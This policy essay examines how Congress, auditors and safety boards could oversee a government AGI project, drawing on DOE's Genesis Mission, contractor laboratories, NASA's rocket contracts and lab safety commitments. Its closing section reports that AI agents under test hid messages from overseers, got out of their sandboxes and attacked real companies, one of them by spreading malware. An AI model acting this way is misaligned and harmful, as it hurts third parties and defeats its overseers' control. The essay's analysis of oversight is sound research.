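Committee reports are normally guidance, but Congress can give them the force of law. GAO, Congress's auditor, explains in *Department of Energy—Application of the Purpose Statute and Antideficiency Act* (2026) that the 2024 energy act made the spending table in its accompanying statement binding, and that the 2025 continuing resolution carried most of those limits forward. The department later told Congress that its 2025 geothermal budget was $488 million, although the table allowed $118 million.

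Spending appeared to exceed the limits in five accounts, including the one for science. GAO could not determine whether the department had broken the law, because the department might have used money left over from earlier years. Neither the department nor the White House budget office had answered GAO's questions. The decision shows how hard it can be for Congress to find out where an agency's money went, even without secrecy, though it does not concern the Genesis Mission. In an AGI project, a laboratory with a large reserve that never expired could continue training for months after Congress stopped funding it.

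### The Genesis Mission's first year

An executive order can assign work to an agency but can't appropriate money for it, so the Energy Department started the Genesis Mission with funds it already had. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, largely at its own national laboratories. The following March, the department offered another $293 million to teams from laboratories, universities and companies. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) adds that Gil justified the effort as a contest with China.

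According to IFP, a science policy think tank, most of this money came from the department's regular research budget or from funds that its laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. The rest came from a 2025 law that gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Congress had approved all the money in some form but had not voted on the Genesis Mission as a program before the work began.

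The program's original order called for faster AI development, better use of supercomputers and a shared platform for scientific research. Within a year, officials had added several aims in quantum computing and the goal of doubling the productivity of American research (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). By July, more than 15 agencies had joined (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

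The Energy Department also has a list of 26 challenges, which range from fusion power to nuclear cleanup. IFP recommends a shorter list and points out that the Manhattan Project had only one goal. But it says shortening the list would be difficult, because different laboratories would benefit from different challenges and members of Congress might oppose the program if it did nothing for their states.

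For fiscal 2027, Trump asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the Genesis Mission and build supercomputers for it. The House committee gave the new office nothing. The following figures come from the Congressional Research Service and the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026):

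| Part of the Energy Department | 2026 budget | President's 2027 request | House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of AI and Quantum | Did not exist | $1.2 billion | Nothing |
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.53 billion |
| Biological and environmental research (within the Office of Science) | $854 million | $396 million | $800 million |
| Nuclear weapons agency | $25.4 billion | $32.8 billion | $27.1 billion |

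According to Kuo, the House committee strongly supported the Genesis Mission's goals but told the department to ensure that Genesis projects fit the original purpose of the programs that paid for them. AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reported in June that the committee also asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure.

*Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (Picon, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were still stuck in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft energy bill on November 12. Wilkinson reports that the draft also rejects the president's $1.2 billion request for the new office, but would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work in three existing offices. That is 39 percent of the request.

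The final amount is still unknown. The department is operating under a continuing resolution that expires at midnight on December 11, 2026, and by late November the two chambers had not agreed on a full-year bill. They could settle on a figure near the Senate's, extend the continuing resolution or let funding lapse.

### The dispute over diverted research money

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, accused the department in June of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that Genesis takes nothing away from the Office of Science's programs, because its AI tools are useful in every field, according to *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026). Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026),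 published in November. He had earlier told a House hearing that the department's new offices would be "complementary" to basic research, according to the science policy news publisher AIP.

Wright's reply doesn't fully answer Foster. If a research budget is fixed, a dollar spent on an AI model can't be spent on an experiment, even if the model later helps the same field. But IFP found that the 26 challenges drew largely on projects already under way at the national laboratories, so some of the money may pay for much the same work under a new name. To settle the question, auditors would need to know which projects the laboratories would have funded without Genesis, and the public records don't show this.

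The president's 2027 request would have created a $1.2 billion AI office while cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion. The House Science Committee says the $1.2 billion would have come from the Office of Science, whereas the Congressional Research Service says it would have come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. The source matters legally, but either way AI would have gained funding while older research lost it. Trump also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, from $8.8 billion to about $4 billion.

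An AGI project could take money from safety research in the same way. A director might pay for a training run with funds meant for a wider program of AI research, and argue that a more capable model would help safety researchers too. That could be true, but the researchers who lost their funding would have no say. The House committee's rule that projects must fit the purpose of the programs funding them would help only if Congress had already set aside money for safety.

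### Budget maximizers or strong legislators?

The Genesis Mission fits Niskanen's picture of an agency that wants a larger budget in several ways. Its goals grew, its officials stressed the Chinese threat, and Gil asked for more money while saying that Congress had already given "fantastic support". But any program director who believed in the work would probably do the same, so we can't tell from these events whether the officials were ambitious or sincerely enthusiastic. The idea also came from the White House rather than from officials trying to enlarge their agency.

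Niskanen's model explains the outcome less well. It assumes that the sponsor can only accept or refuse the agency's offer, but here appropriators refused the new office, offered smaller sums through existing offices and attached conditions. They could do this because the department already had laboratories and programs that would continue whatever happened to the request. This is closer to Miller and Moe's model, in which the result depends on how the committee bargains.

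Still, the House committee chose to spend slightly more than the president requested. Its $8.53 billion for the Office of Science alone exceeds the $8.38 billion he requested for all the department's civilian science offices, including the new one. The committee used its control over how the money was divided mostly to protect established programs and the laboratories and universities that depend on them.

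Even when Trump appealed to national security, the House committee did not give him all he wanted. He sought 29 percent more for the nuclear weapons agency, and the committee offered 7 percent. Congress might be more generous to an AGI project if it believed China was about to win, but these figures are a reason to doubt that it would pay whatever the president asked.

Legislators had much less influence over the program before they voted on its budget. The department started the Genesis Mission with about $613 million in awards from money it already controlled. Existing budgets are far too small to build and run the largest data centers, so Congress would probably vote before a state-run AGI effort reached the frontier. But a smaller group could still choose its technical approach, recruit its staff and make promises to the White House before any committee considered whether the project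 was safe. That is another reason for Congress to attach its safety conditions to the first budget request.

### Laboratories run by contractors

Much of the Energy Department's money goes to contractors. The department owns 17 national laboratories, but contractors run 16 of them. At these government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, the contractor employs the scientists, and the government covers the contractor's costs and also pays it a fee. A small office of federal officials supervises the contractor and usually grades its performance each year.

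Under this arrangement, the government can replace the contractor and keep the laboratory, because most of the staff start working for the new operator. It lacks this power over a private AI company. For example, in February 2014, a drum of nuclear waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong material burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radiation. The department cut the Los Alamos operator's fee for that year by about 90 percent and later put the contract up for competition. A new operator took over in 2018.

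The change of contractor was only partial, because the University of California, which had run Los Alamos since 1943, belonged to the partnership that lost the contract and belongs to the one that replaced it. Few organizations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so even a contractor that loses its contract may be hard to replace. The penalty also came only after the accident. A fee cut is a useful warning to other contractors when an accident closes a waste site for three years, but it would be of little use after an irreversible AGI accident.

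In 1990, GAO put the department's contract management on its High-Risk List of programs especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement. It removed the Office of Science, which uses the same kind of contract, in 2009 after the office's management improved, so contractor-run laboratories need not be badly supervised. But the listing now covers only the offices responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear cleanup, and the nuclear weapons program resembles a secret AGI effort more closely than open research does.

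GAO is concerned that officials keep using the same arrangement out of habit. *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016) found that the department had not considered alternatives to this kind of contract for 16 of its 22 major sites. GAO is also concerned that contractors have to check their own suppliers. *Actions Needed to Strengthen Subcontract Oversight* (2019) found more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs that nobody had audited as required. If a government can fail to get invoices audited, even though they have a standard format and can be checked for correctness, it would probably have more trouble checking whether an AI contractor's subcontractors had tested a model properly.

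Supervision also requires enough staff. According to Zhang, GAO found that the department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which manages large energy projects, lost 85 percent of its staff in 2025, including everyone who did independent assessments. Wright told Congress that several dozen people still oversee the projects from other parts of the department. The department has also merged six scientific advisory committees into one. Foster complained that the department was choosing projects without an "independent set of eyes", while Wright said it was hearing from more outside voices than before. An AGI project could likewise lose its supervisors while its contractor kept growing.

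### Cost-plus contracts and the Space Launch System

Governments usually pay for new technology through cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a contractor's allowable costs and add a fee. A fixed-price contract pays an agreed amount however much the work costs. Suppose a project should cost $1,000 million and the contractor expects to earn $70 million, but the cost rises to $1,500 million. Under a fixed price of $1,070 million, the contractor loses $430 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, it still earns $70 million and the government pays $1,570 million.

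Reimbursing contractors' costs has a safety advantage, because they save no money by skipping a test. Companies may also refuse to bid a fixed price for something nobody has built. An AGI project would almost certainly use cost-plus contracts for its research, so the fee would be the government's main financial tool for encouraging care.

Many cost-plus contracts include an award fee, which officials set by grading the contractor's work. In principle, this lets them reward qualities they can't define in advance. The Space Launch System, NASA's rocket for sending astronauts toward the Moon, shows how the method can fail. Congress ordered the rocket in 2010 and told NASA to reuse parts, contracts and workers from the shuttle program where practical.

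NASA's inspector general examined Boeing's contract for the rocket's main stages in *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Stages Contract* (2018). The inspector general projected that Boeing would spend $8.9 billion by 2021, twice the amount originally planned, and found that delivery of the first stage had slipped by two and a half years. Yet NASA had rated the company's work "very good" or "excellent" in every graded period since 2012 and paid it $323 million, about 90 percent of the available fees. The inspector general questioned nearly $64 million of those payments.

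The contracts for the rocket's boosters and engines had similar problems. NASA had expected four of them to cost $7 billion over 14 years. By the time of the inspector general's 2023 audit, *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts*, the estimate had risen to at least $13.1 billion over nearly 25 years. Cost-plus contracts can't explain all of the overruns, because old shuttle hardware also proved much harder to adapt than NASA had assumed.

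A third audit, *NASA's Management of Space Launch System Block 1B Development* (2024), is more relevant to safety. It examined a planned upgrade to the rocket. Over two years, Defense Department inspectors had issued Boeing 71 formal requests to correct quality problems at its New Orleans factory. The inspector general blamed many of the problems on a shortage of trained and experienced workers, and recommended that NASA penalize Boeing financially for breaking quality rules. NASA declined, replying that it could already do so through award fees, which was a weak assurance given how it had graded Boeing before.

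These audits don't show that the rocket was unsafe. The inspectors did find the defects, and the rocket's first flight, without a crew, succeeded in November 2022. Fixed prices don't guarantee quality. NASA bought Boeing's Starliner capsule at a fixed price, and in 2024 sent it home without its crew after thruster failures and helium leaks. The record is better evidence about supervision than about either form of contract. A buyer that gives high marks to late, expensive work loses its best means of getting the contractor to improve.

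Officials would find it even harder to grade an AGI contractor fairly. Boeing's supervisors could see missed delivery dates and count faulty welds, but an AGI contractor might deliver every model on time with dangerous flaws that nobody had found. If the grade depended mostly on benchmark scores and punctuality, the contractor would be paid to hurry, and the cost-plus contract would no longer do much to protect testing. Officials could reduce this danger by letting an outside testing group decide a large part of the fee and by rewarding the contractor for reporting flaws before anyone else found them.

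### A market with few suppliers

NASA's generous ratings may also reflect its lack of alternatives, since no other company was ready to take over Boeing's work on the rocket. In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) studied how this kind of dependence affects government buying. A wave of mergers in the 1990s left the Defense Department with far fewer large suppliers. The mergers affected some products much more than others, so Carril and Duggan could compare how contracts changed across markets.

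Where concentration increased, the department awarded more money without competition or after receiving only one bid, and it shifted from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts. However, Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of large weapons or in total spending on the affected products. They infer that the department had enough bargaining power to hold prices down because it was often the only customer.

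Only the first half of this result is likely to apply to frontier AI. A government looking for a company to build AGI would have perhaps three or four serious candidates, so it could expect little competition and a cost-plus contract. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also earn large sums from businesses and consumers, so they could turn down a contract they disliked, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded new terms. The restraint on prices that Carril and Duggan found in defense would therefore be weaker.

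A government could make itself the only customer by banning frontier training elsewhere and merging the labs. This would give it more power over the supplier, but it would have no other supplier to turn to or compare with, and each side could badly damage the other by walking away. Owning the data centers and model weights would help the government because it could then threaten to bring in a new operator, as the US government did at Los Alamos, but the threat would be believable only if most of the researchers were willing to stay.

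### Dependence and capture

The Genesis Mission already relies on companies for much of what it needs. Wilkinson reports that industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. That is more than five times the Senate draft's limit for Genesis-related work. But the two figures aren't fully comparable, since donated computing power may cost a company less than its stated value, and the commitments may cover several years.

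About 70 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA, now belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium. Members gain access to the Energy Department's data, expertise and equipment, according to IFP. Scientists get to use better models than the department could build on its current budget. IFP supports such partnerships as long as public researchers learn from the companies instead of just handing over money and data.

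This dependence would become capture only if officials began to favor the companies, for example by giving one of them data it shouldn't have or ignoring a failed safety test. There is no public evidence that this has happened in the Genesis Mission. NASA's award fees to Boeing are more suspicious, but optimism, poor grading rules and the lack of another supplier could explain them without favoritism. The inspector general questioned the payments but did not accuse anyone of corruption.

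Proving capture requires evidence that a decision favored a company and evidence of why it was made. Investigators had both in the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official who handled aircraft purchases from Boeing. She pleaded guilty in 2004 to discussing a job at the company while still handling its contracts, and admitted agreeing to an excessive price for tanker aircraft as a "parting gift". A court sentenced her to nine months in prison. Such clear evidence is rare, so a lack of proven cases doesn't show that capture is rare.

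Dependence on contractors can weaken safety even if every official is honest. Suppose the Genesis Mission gets $468 million from Congress and $800 million worth of computing power a year from three companies. An official who finds a serious flaw in one company's model knows that the program might lose a large part of its resources if he warns the public. He may still issue the warning, but he has a reason to ask for another test first or to settle the matter privately.

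Company contributions also reduce Congress's control. Appropriators refused $1.2 billion for the new AI office, yet the program can keep growing with computing power they never voted on. A president who wanted to start an AGI project without waiting for Congress could ask companies for the same kind of help. Congress could limit this by requiring agencies to report large gifts and get its approval before a program comes to depend on them. It could also pay for enough computing power for government testers to examine a company's model without that company's help.

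## Legal records: governments regulating their own agencies

Auditors, testers and safety boards can restrain a state-run AGI effort only if one part of the government can make another part obey. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted that it can, arguing in *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977) that an agency can often regulate a company more easily than it can regulate another agency.

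Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, sorts their argument into four obstacles:

- A regulator can threaten a private hospital's Medicare payments, but a veterans' hospital gets its own money from Congress.
- Agencies can plead competing goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, polluted more than most private utilities, but its mission was to supply cheap power to poor people.
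- A regulator can cancel a company's contract or take it to court, but it has no control over another agency's budget or staff.
- Agencies can find allies elsewhere in government, and most constitutional scholars thought that courts could not settle disputes between them.

An AGI project would probably have all four advantages, with national survival as its competing goal and the president as its ally.

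Koppell objects that regulators rarely cut off a hospital's money in practice, and that those who oversee companies also balance competing goals. Wilson and Rachal also gave examples only of public bodies, so they could not show that private ones are easier to regulate. Koppell's small pilot study of published cases, which he coded himself, found no dramatic difference overall, though public bodies differed in their culture and in how far courts got involved. Konisky and Teodoro later found that public facilities broke more rules and paid fewer fines than private ones, which is better evidence for Wilson and Rachal's view.

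### Four legal obstacles

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue or fine the US government unless Congress has consented, and courts read that consent narrowly. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not make federal facilities get state air permits, even though Congress had told those facilities to obey state pollution standards. Congress lets people sue over ordinary negligence by federal employees, but not over officials' policy judgements. After fertilizer from a government program exploded in Texas City in 1947 and killed more than 500 people, the Court refused compensation on those grounds. A decision to shorten the testing of an AI model might well count as a policy judgement too, so a state laboratory would be less exposed to lawsuits than a company.

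The second obstacle is the view that one executive agency cannot sue another. The Justice Department represents most agencies in court, and it has long held that two agencies under the same president have no real legal dispute, because the president can settle their disagreements. A 1979 executive order directs them to take such disagreements to the attorney general. There are exceptions for bodies with their own lawyers. In 2002, for example, a federal appeals court let the TVA challenge an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order.

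Private citizens can sometimes sue where an agency can't. The Cato Institute's *Snail Darters* describes a 1978 case in which opponents of a $100 million Tennessee Valley Authority dam persuaded the Supreme Court that finishing it would illegally wipe out the snail darter, a three-inch fish. Congress exempted the dam from the law the next year, and the agency finished it. Citizens could use a similar right to stop an illegal training run, but only if they knew about it, and Congress could still exempt the run from the law.

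The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so states can't directly regulate federal operations without Congress's permission. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that this protection can cover a federal facility run by a private company. In 2022 the Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for sick workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law singled out the federal government and its contractors.

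Secrecy can defeat a case that gets past all the other obstacles. In 1994 workers from a secret Air Force base in Nevada, known as Area 51, sued over toxic waste that they said the base had burned in open pits. President Clinton exempted the base from having to disclose classified information under the hazardous waste law, and an appeals court ended the case in 1998 because the case could not continue without revealing state secrets. The EPA had inspected the base, but the workers couldn't see what it found. People harmed by a classified AI model would have the same trouble proving what the laboratory did.

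### How Congress removed one obstacle

In 1986 Ohio sued the Energy Department over pollution from its uranium plant at Fernald. The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (April 1992) that states could fine the department to make it obey a court order but not to punish it for past violations. A state therefore could not fine the department for a plant that had dumped waste illegally for five years but stopped just before the court hearing.

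Congress was already working on a bill to change this, the Federal Facility Compliance Act, and President George H. W. Bush signed it that October. The act made federal agencies liable for hazardous waste fines, including fines for past violations. It also let the EPA issue orders to other agencies as it would to a company, although an agency can first ask for a meeting with the head of the EPA. Federal employees can face criminal penalties but don't have to pay civil fines themselves.

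The act has large gaps. It covers hazardous waste but not water pollution, so the Court's ruling still protects agencies from punitive fines under the Clean Water Act. The act also gave the Energy Department three more years before states could fine it for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. The president can also exempt a site for a year at a time if doing so is in the country's "paramount interest". Clinton used this power in Nevada.

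Congress could pass a similar act for AI that let a regulator fine a federal laboratory and let states sue it. State lawsuits would be especially useful because state officials don't work for the president. But hazardous waste law defines violations in detail, whereas a law on AGI would have to rely partly on judgements about whether testing was adequate. A state would also need access to the test results, which an exemption like the one in Nevada could block.

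### The Energy Department as its own regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974 to end this conflict of interest. Three House Democrats reminded Energy Secretary Chris Wright of this history in a letter covered by the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of commercial reactors, but the nuclear weapons sites ended up in the Energy Department, which still regulates most of their nuclear safety itself. The department writes the rules, inspects the sites, fines contractors and grants exemptions. It also used its own authority to approve the reactors for the July 2026 deadline.

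During the Cold War, the government shielded weapons production from independent oversight, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board can investigate, hold hearings, require reports from the Department of Energy and recommend changes. The energy secretary must answer a recommendation but can reject it, as the department did with one on the safety of tritium facilities in South Carolina. The board cannot fine anyone, license a facility or order it to stop work.

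The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair retired, leaving only two members, according to the DNFSB Office of Inspector General (2025). One of them, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended that October. Patricia Lee was the only member in July 2026, and by November the White House had still not nominated enough people to restore the board. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations, its main tool, though its staff can still inspect sites and ask for documents.

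The department has also been refusing more of the staff's requests. In July 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no denials for the previous six months. A year later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress of eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. The department had granted permanent exemptions from its nuclear safety rules to two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. It then refused to show the board the technical reviews behind the exemptions, saying the reviews were for internal use only. The board also had to abandon a review of equipment that prevents stray electricity from reaching nuclear explosives.

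The department set out its legal position in a March 2026 memo, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board attached to a letter of complaint to Wright in April. The memo calls the board "an advisory agency" without enforcement powers. It tells field offices to withhold draft safety rules and to have headquarters review any request that might exceed the board's authority. The department argues that it must protect executive privilege and that the board has no authority over weapon design or non-nuclear buildings.

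The board cannot give the department orders, as the department says, but the law gives the department little support for restricting the board's access. The department must provide "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, with narrow exceptions, such as for people without a security clearance. Congress strengthened that wording in 2019 after the department had tried similar restrictions, and GAO later confirmed that the board may see draft documents. However, the board probably couldn't sue the department, so it can only complain to the secretary and Congress. In November 2026, the board still lacked full access to the department's nuclear site in Nevada, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

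The board worked better for most of the previous three decades, when the department usually cooperated. It is now in trouble as the department increases weapons production and rewrites its own rules. In August the department revised 46 operating directives and canceled four, in an initiative called Project Velocity. It says it is replacing procedural compliance with accountability for performance. In November lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate whether contractors had influenced the changes, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. They fear, among other things, the loss of standardized injury reports, which outsiders would need to judge performance.

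### AI laws and a state laboratory

Lawmakers wrote most current AI laws with companies in mind:

| Rules | Who is covered | Would they cover a US government laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Almost certainly not |
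| EU AI Act | Companies and public authorities that supply AI in the EU | Only if it supplied a model there for purposes other than defense or national security |
| White House memo of April 2025 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Partly, if the work was civilian |

SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, and American courts usually presume that "person" does not include the government. A laboratory funded by appropriations also has no revenue in the ordinary sense, and federal supremacy would block California from regulating it anyway. A company that ran the laboratory under contract would still have to follow SB 53 for its commercial models but could argue that its federal work was exempt. SB 53 also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company's published safety plan need not cover what the government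 might lawfully do with the model.

The EU AI Act counts a public authority as a provider of AI if it develops a model and puts it on the market, so a civilian European laboratory could be covered. But the act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever owns them. A laboratory that used its model only for internal research would also avoid many of the act's duties. For the worst violations, a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide revenue, while an EU institution can be fined at most €1.5 million. Each member country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

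The White House memo requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. These rules apply when an AI system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, so training a dangerous model in a laboratory might not trigger them. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency has to report waivers to the White House budget office and publish a summary, but the officer who grants them works for the agency that wants them. The memo does not cover national security systems.

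So a secret federal AGI project could probably train a model without breaking any of these rules, even if it did no safety testing. Congress would need to write duties specifically for the project.

### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board of technical experts would be led by civilians and rule on both how the project trains its models and how it uses them internally. Before each major step, technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the nuclear safety board, but their decisions would be binding, as the NRC's are.

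The recent history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows that a regulator can have binding power over an industry without being independent of the president. Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025. The commission is also rewriting its rules under a presidential order, and a September 2026 letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website lists 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents as part of that effort. Congress could forbid the president to fire members of an AI board without good cause, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the head of an agency with a single director, and in 2025 it let Trump keep dismissed members of two boards out of office while they sued.

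A president would be less able to weaken an AI board by leaving seats empty if the project needed the board's approval to proceed. A president can weaken the nuclear safety board by not nominating members, because the weapons sites keep operating without its advice. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the project could not pass its next checkpoint if the AI board lacked a quorum, so the president would have a reason to fill the seats.

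Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority for the most dangerous steps, but the rule would also need to specify how the supermajority is counted. If it meant two-thirds of all five seats, four members would have to agree, so any two could block a training run. If it meant two-thirds of the members in office, a president could leave two seats empty and would then need only two votes. Limiting each party to three seats, as the nuclear safety board's law does, would help only under the first rule.

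A president might still order the laboratory to ignore the board, perhaps by claiming wartime powers. To challenge the order, the board would need its own lawyers and a clear right to sue, and a court might decide that the executive branch should settle the dispute itself. States or citizens could sue instead if Congress let them, but they would have to show that the project threatened them with a concrete injury, which is hard when the danger is uncertain and the evidence is secret.

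### Pauses, dissent and audits

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any worried member of the technical staff halt a training run through a designated colleague. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. Unlike a lawsuit, this process is fast enough for an emergency. Officials who fear blame may avoid signing anything, so the run should stay stopped until the board votes to restart it.

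No outside body could physically stop a president from ordering a restart. Congress could make the order harder to carry out by banning spending on training during a pause. Officials who knowingly violated the ban could go to prison under the Antideficiency Act, though prosecutors have apparently never used that penalty, and a president could pardon the officials. The ban might work mainly by giving nervous officials a legal reason to refuse.

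For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel modeled on the NRC's. A panel of three people, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to resolve each complaint. A representative could speak for the employee to preserve anonymity, and the employee could appeal. She notes that nobody has tested whether whistleblower law protects people who use such channels. The law protects contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger", but an AI researcher may have only a reasonable suspicion, so she suggests extending protection to reports based on reasonable suspicion.

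Security clearances would remain a problem even with better wording. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals cannot second-guess a decision to deny someone a clearance. A classified laboratory could therefore remove a critic by taking away the clearance the job requires. The agencies that protect whistleblowers are also vulnerable. In 2025 the Court kept dismissed members of two boards out of office, and the appeals board was one of them. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* that several newly confirmed officials will lead agencies that the administration has downsized or otherwise weakened.

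Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an internal audit team, possibly under a special inspector general with AI expertise, and a separate team to estimate the risk at each checkpoint. Inspectors general can demand records and receive complaints, but they cannot order a project to stop. If the project belonged to the Pentagon, the defense secretary could block an audit on national security grounds, although Congress would have to be told.

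The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give the notice and fire them again. An AGI project's auditors would have more protection if the law required them to send serious findings to Congress immediately, because legislators would already have the findings if the president then fired an auditor.

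## Operating record: commercial AI labs under competition

Today's frontier labs don't need permission from Congress or a safety board to train a model. Their executives decide how much testing is enough, while customers, investors and rival labs give them reasons to hurry.

### Reasons to hurry and reasons for care

The lab with the best model wins customers, and its sales and share price help pay for the chips its next model needs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for slower AI development while his company led the race and prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that anyone in that position should police the industry.

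Liability and reputation encourage care. People can sue a company whose negligence harms them. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so lawsuits discourage ordinary accidents more than catastrophes. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei himself says liability is not enough without regulation. A good reputation attracts customers and researchers.

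Fear of being overtaken may be the strongest pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The statement describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two labs would each gain 6 if both slowed down and 3 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 8 and the other would gain 1. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 3 instead of 6.

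### Weaker promises and shorter tests

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that listed the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

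Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, as Shapero reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). This could be true if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but every lab can believe that about itself. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

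OpenAI had made a more limited change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The shorter schedule doesn't prove that testing got worse, since automated tests can cover a lot in a few days, but it leaves people less time to investigate strange results.

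Competition doesn't explain everything the labs do. In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it risked its government business by refusing the Pentagon's demands. It was apparently more willing to lose a customer than to fall behind other labs.

### Tests that reached real companies

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training discovered that they could leave each other messages in an internal service for storing software packages. They also found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know that the agents were using it as a message board or how much they were communicating. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing.

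The agents then had to solve a set of hacking exercises, some of which may have been impossible. They rebuilt the message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and admitted responsibility the next day.

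OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had also left out many of its product safeguards, partly to measure what the models could do without them.

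Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model uploaded malicious software to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic admitted that it and its testing partner could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests as they happened.

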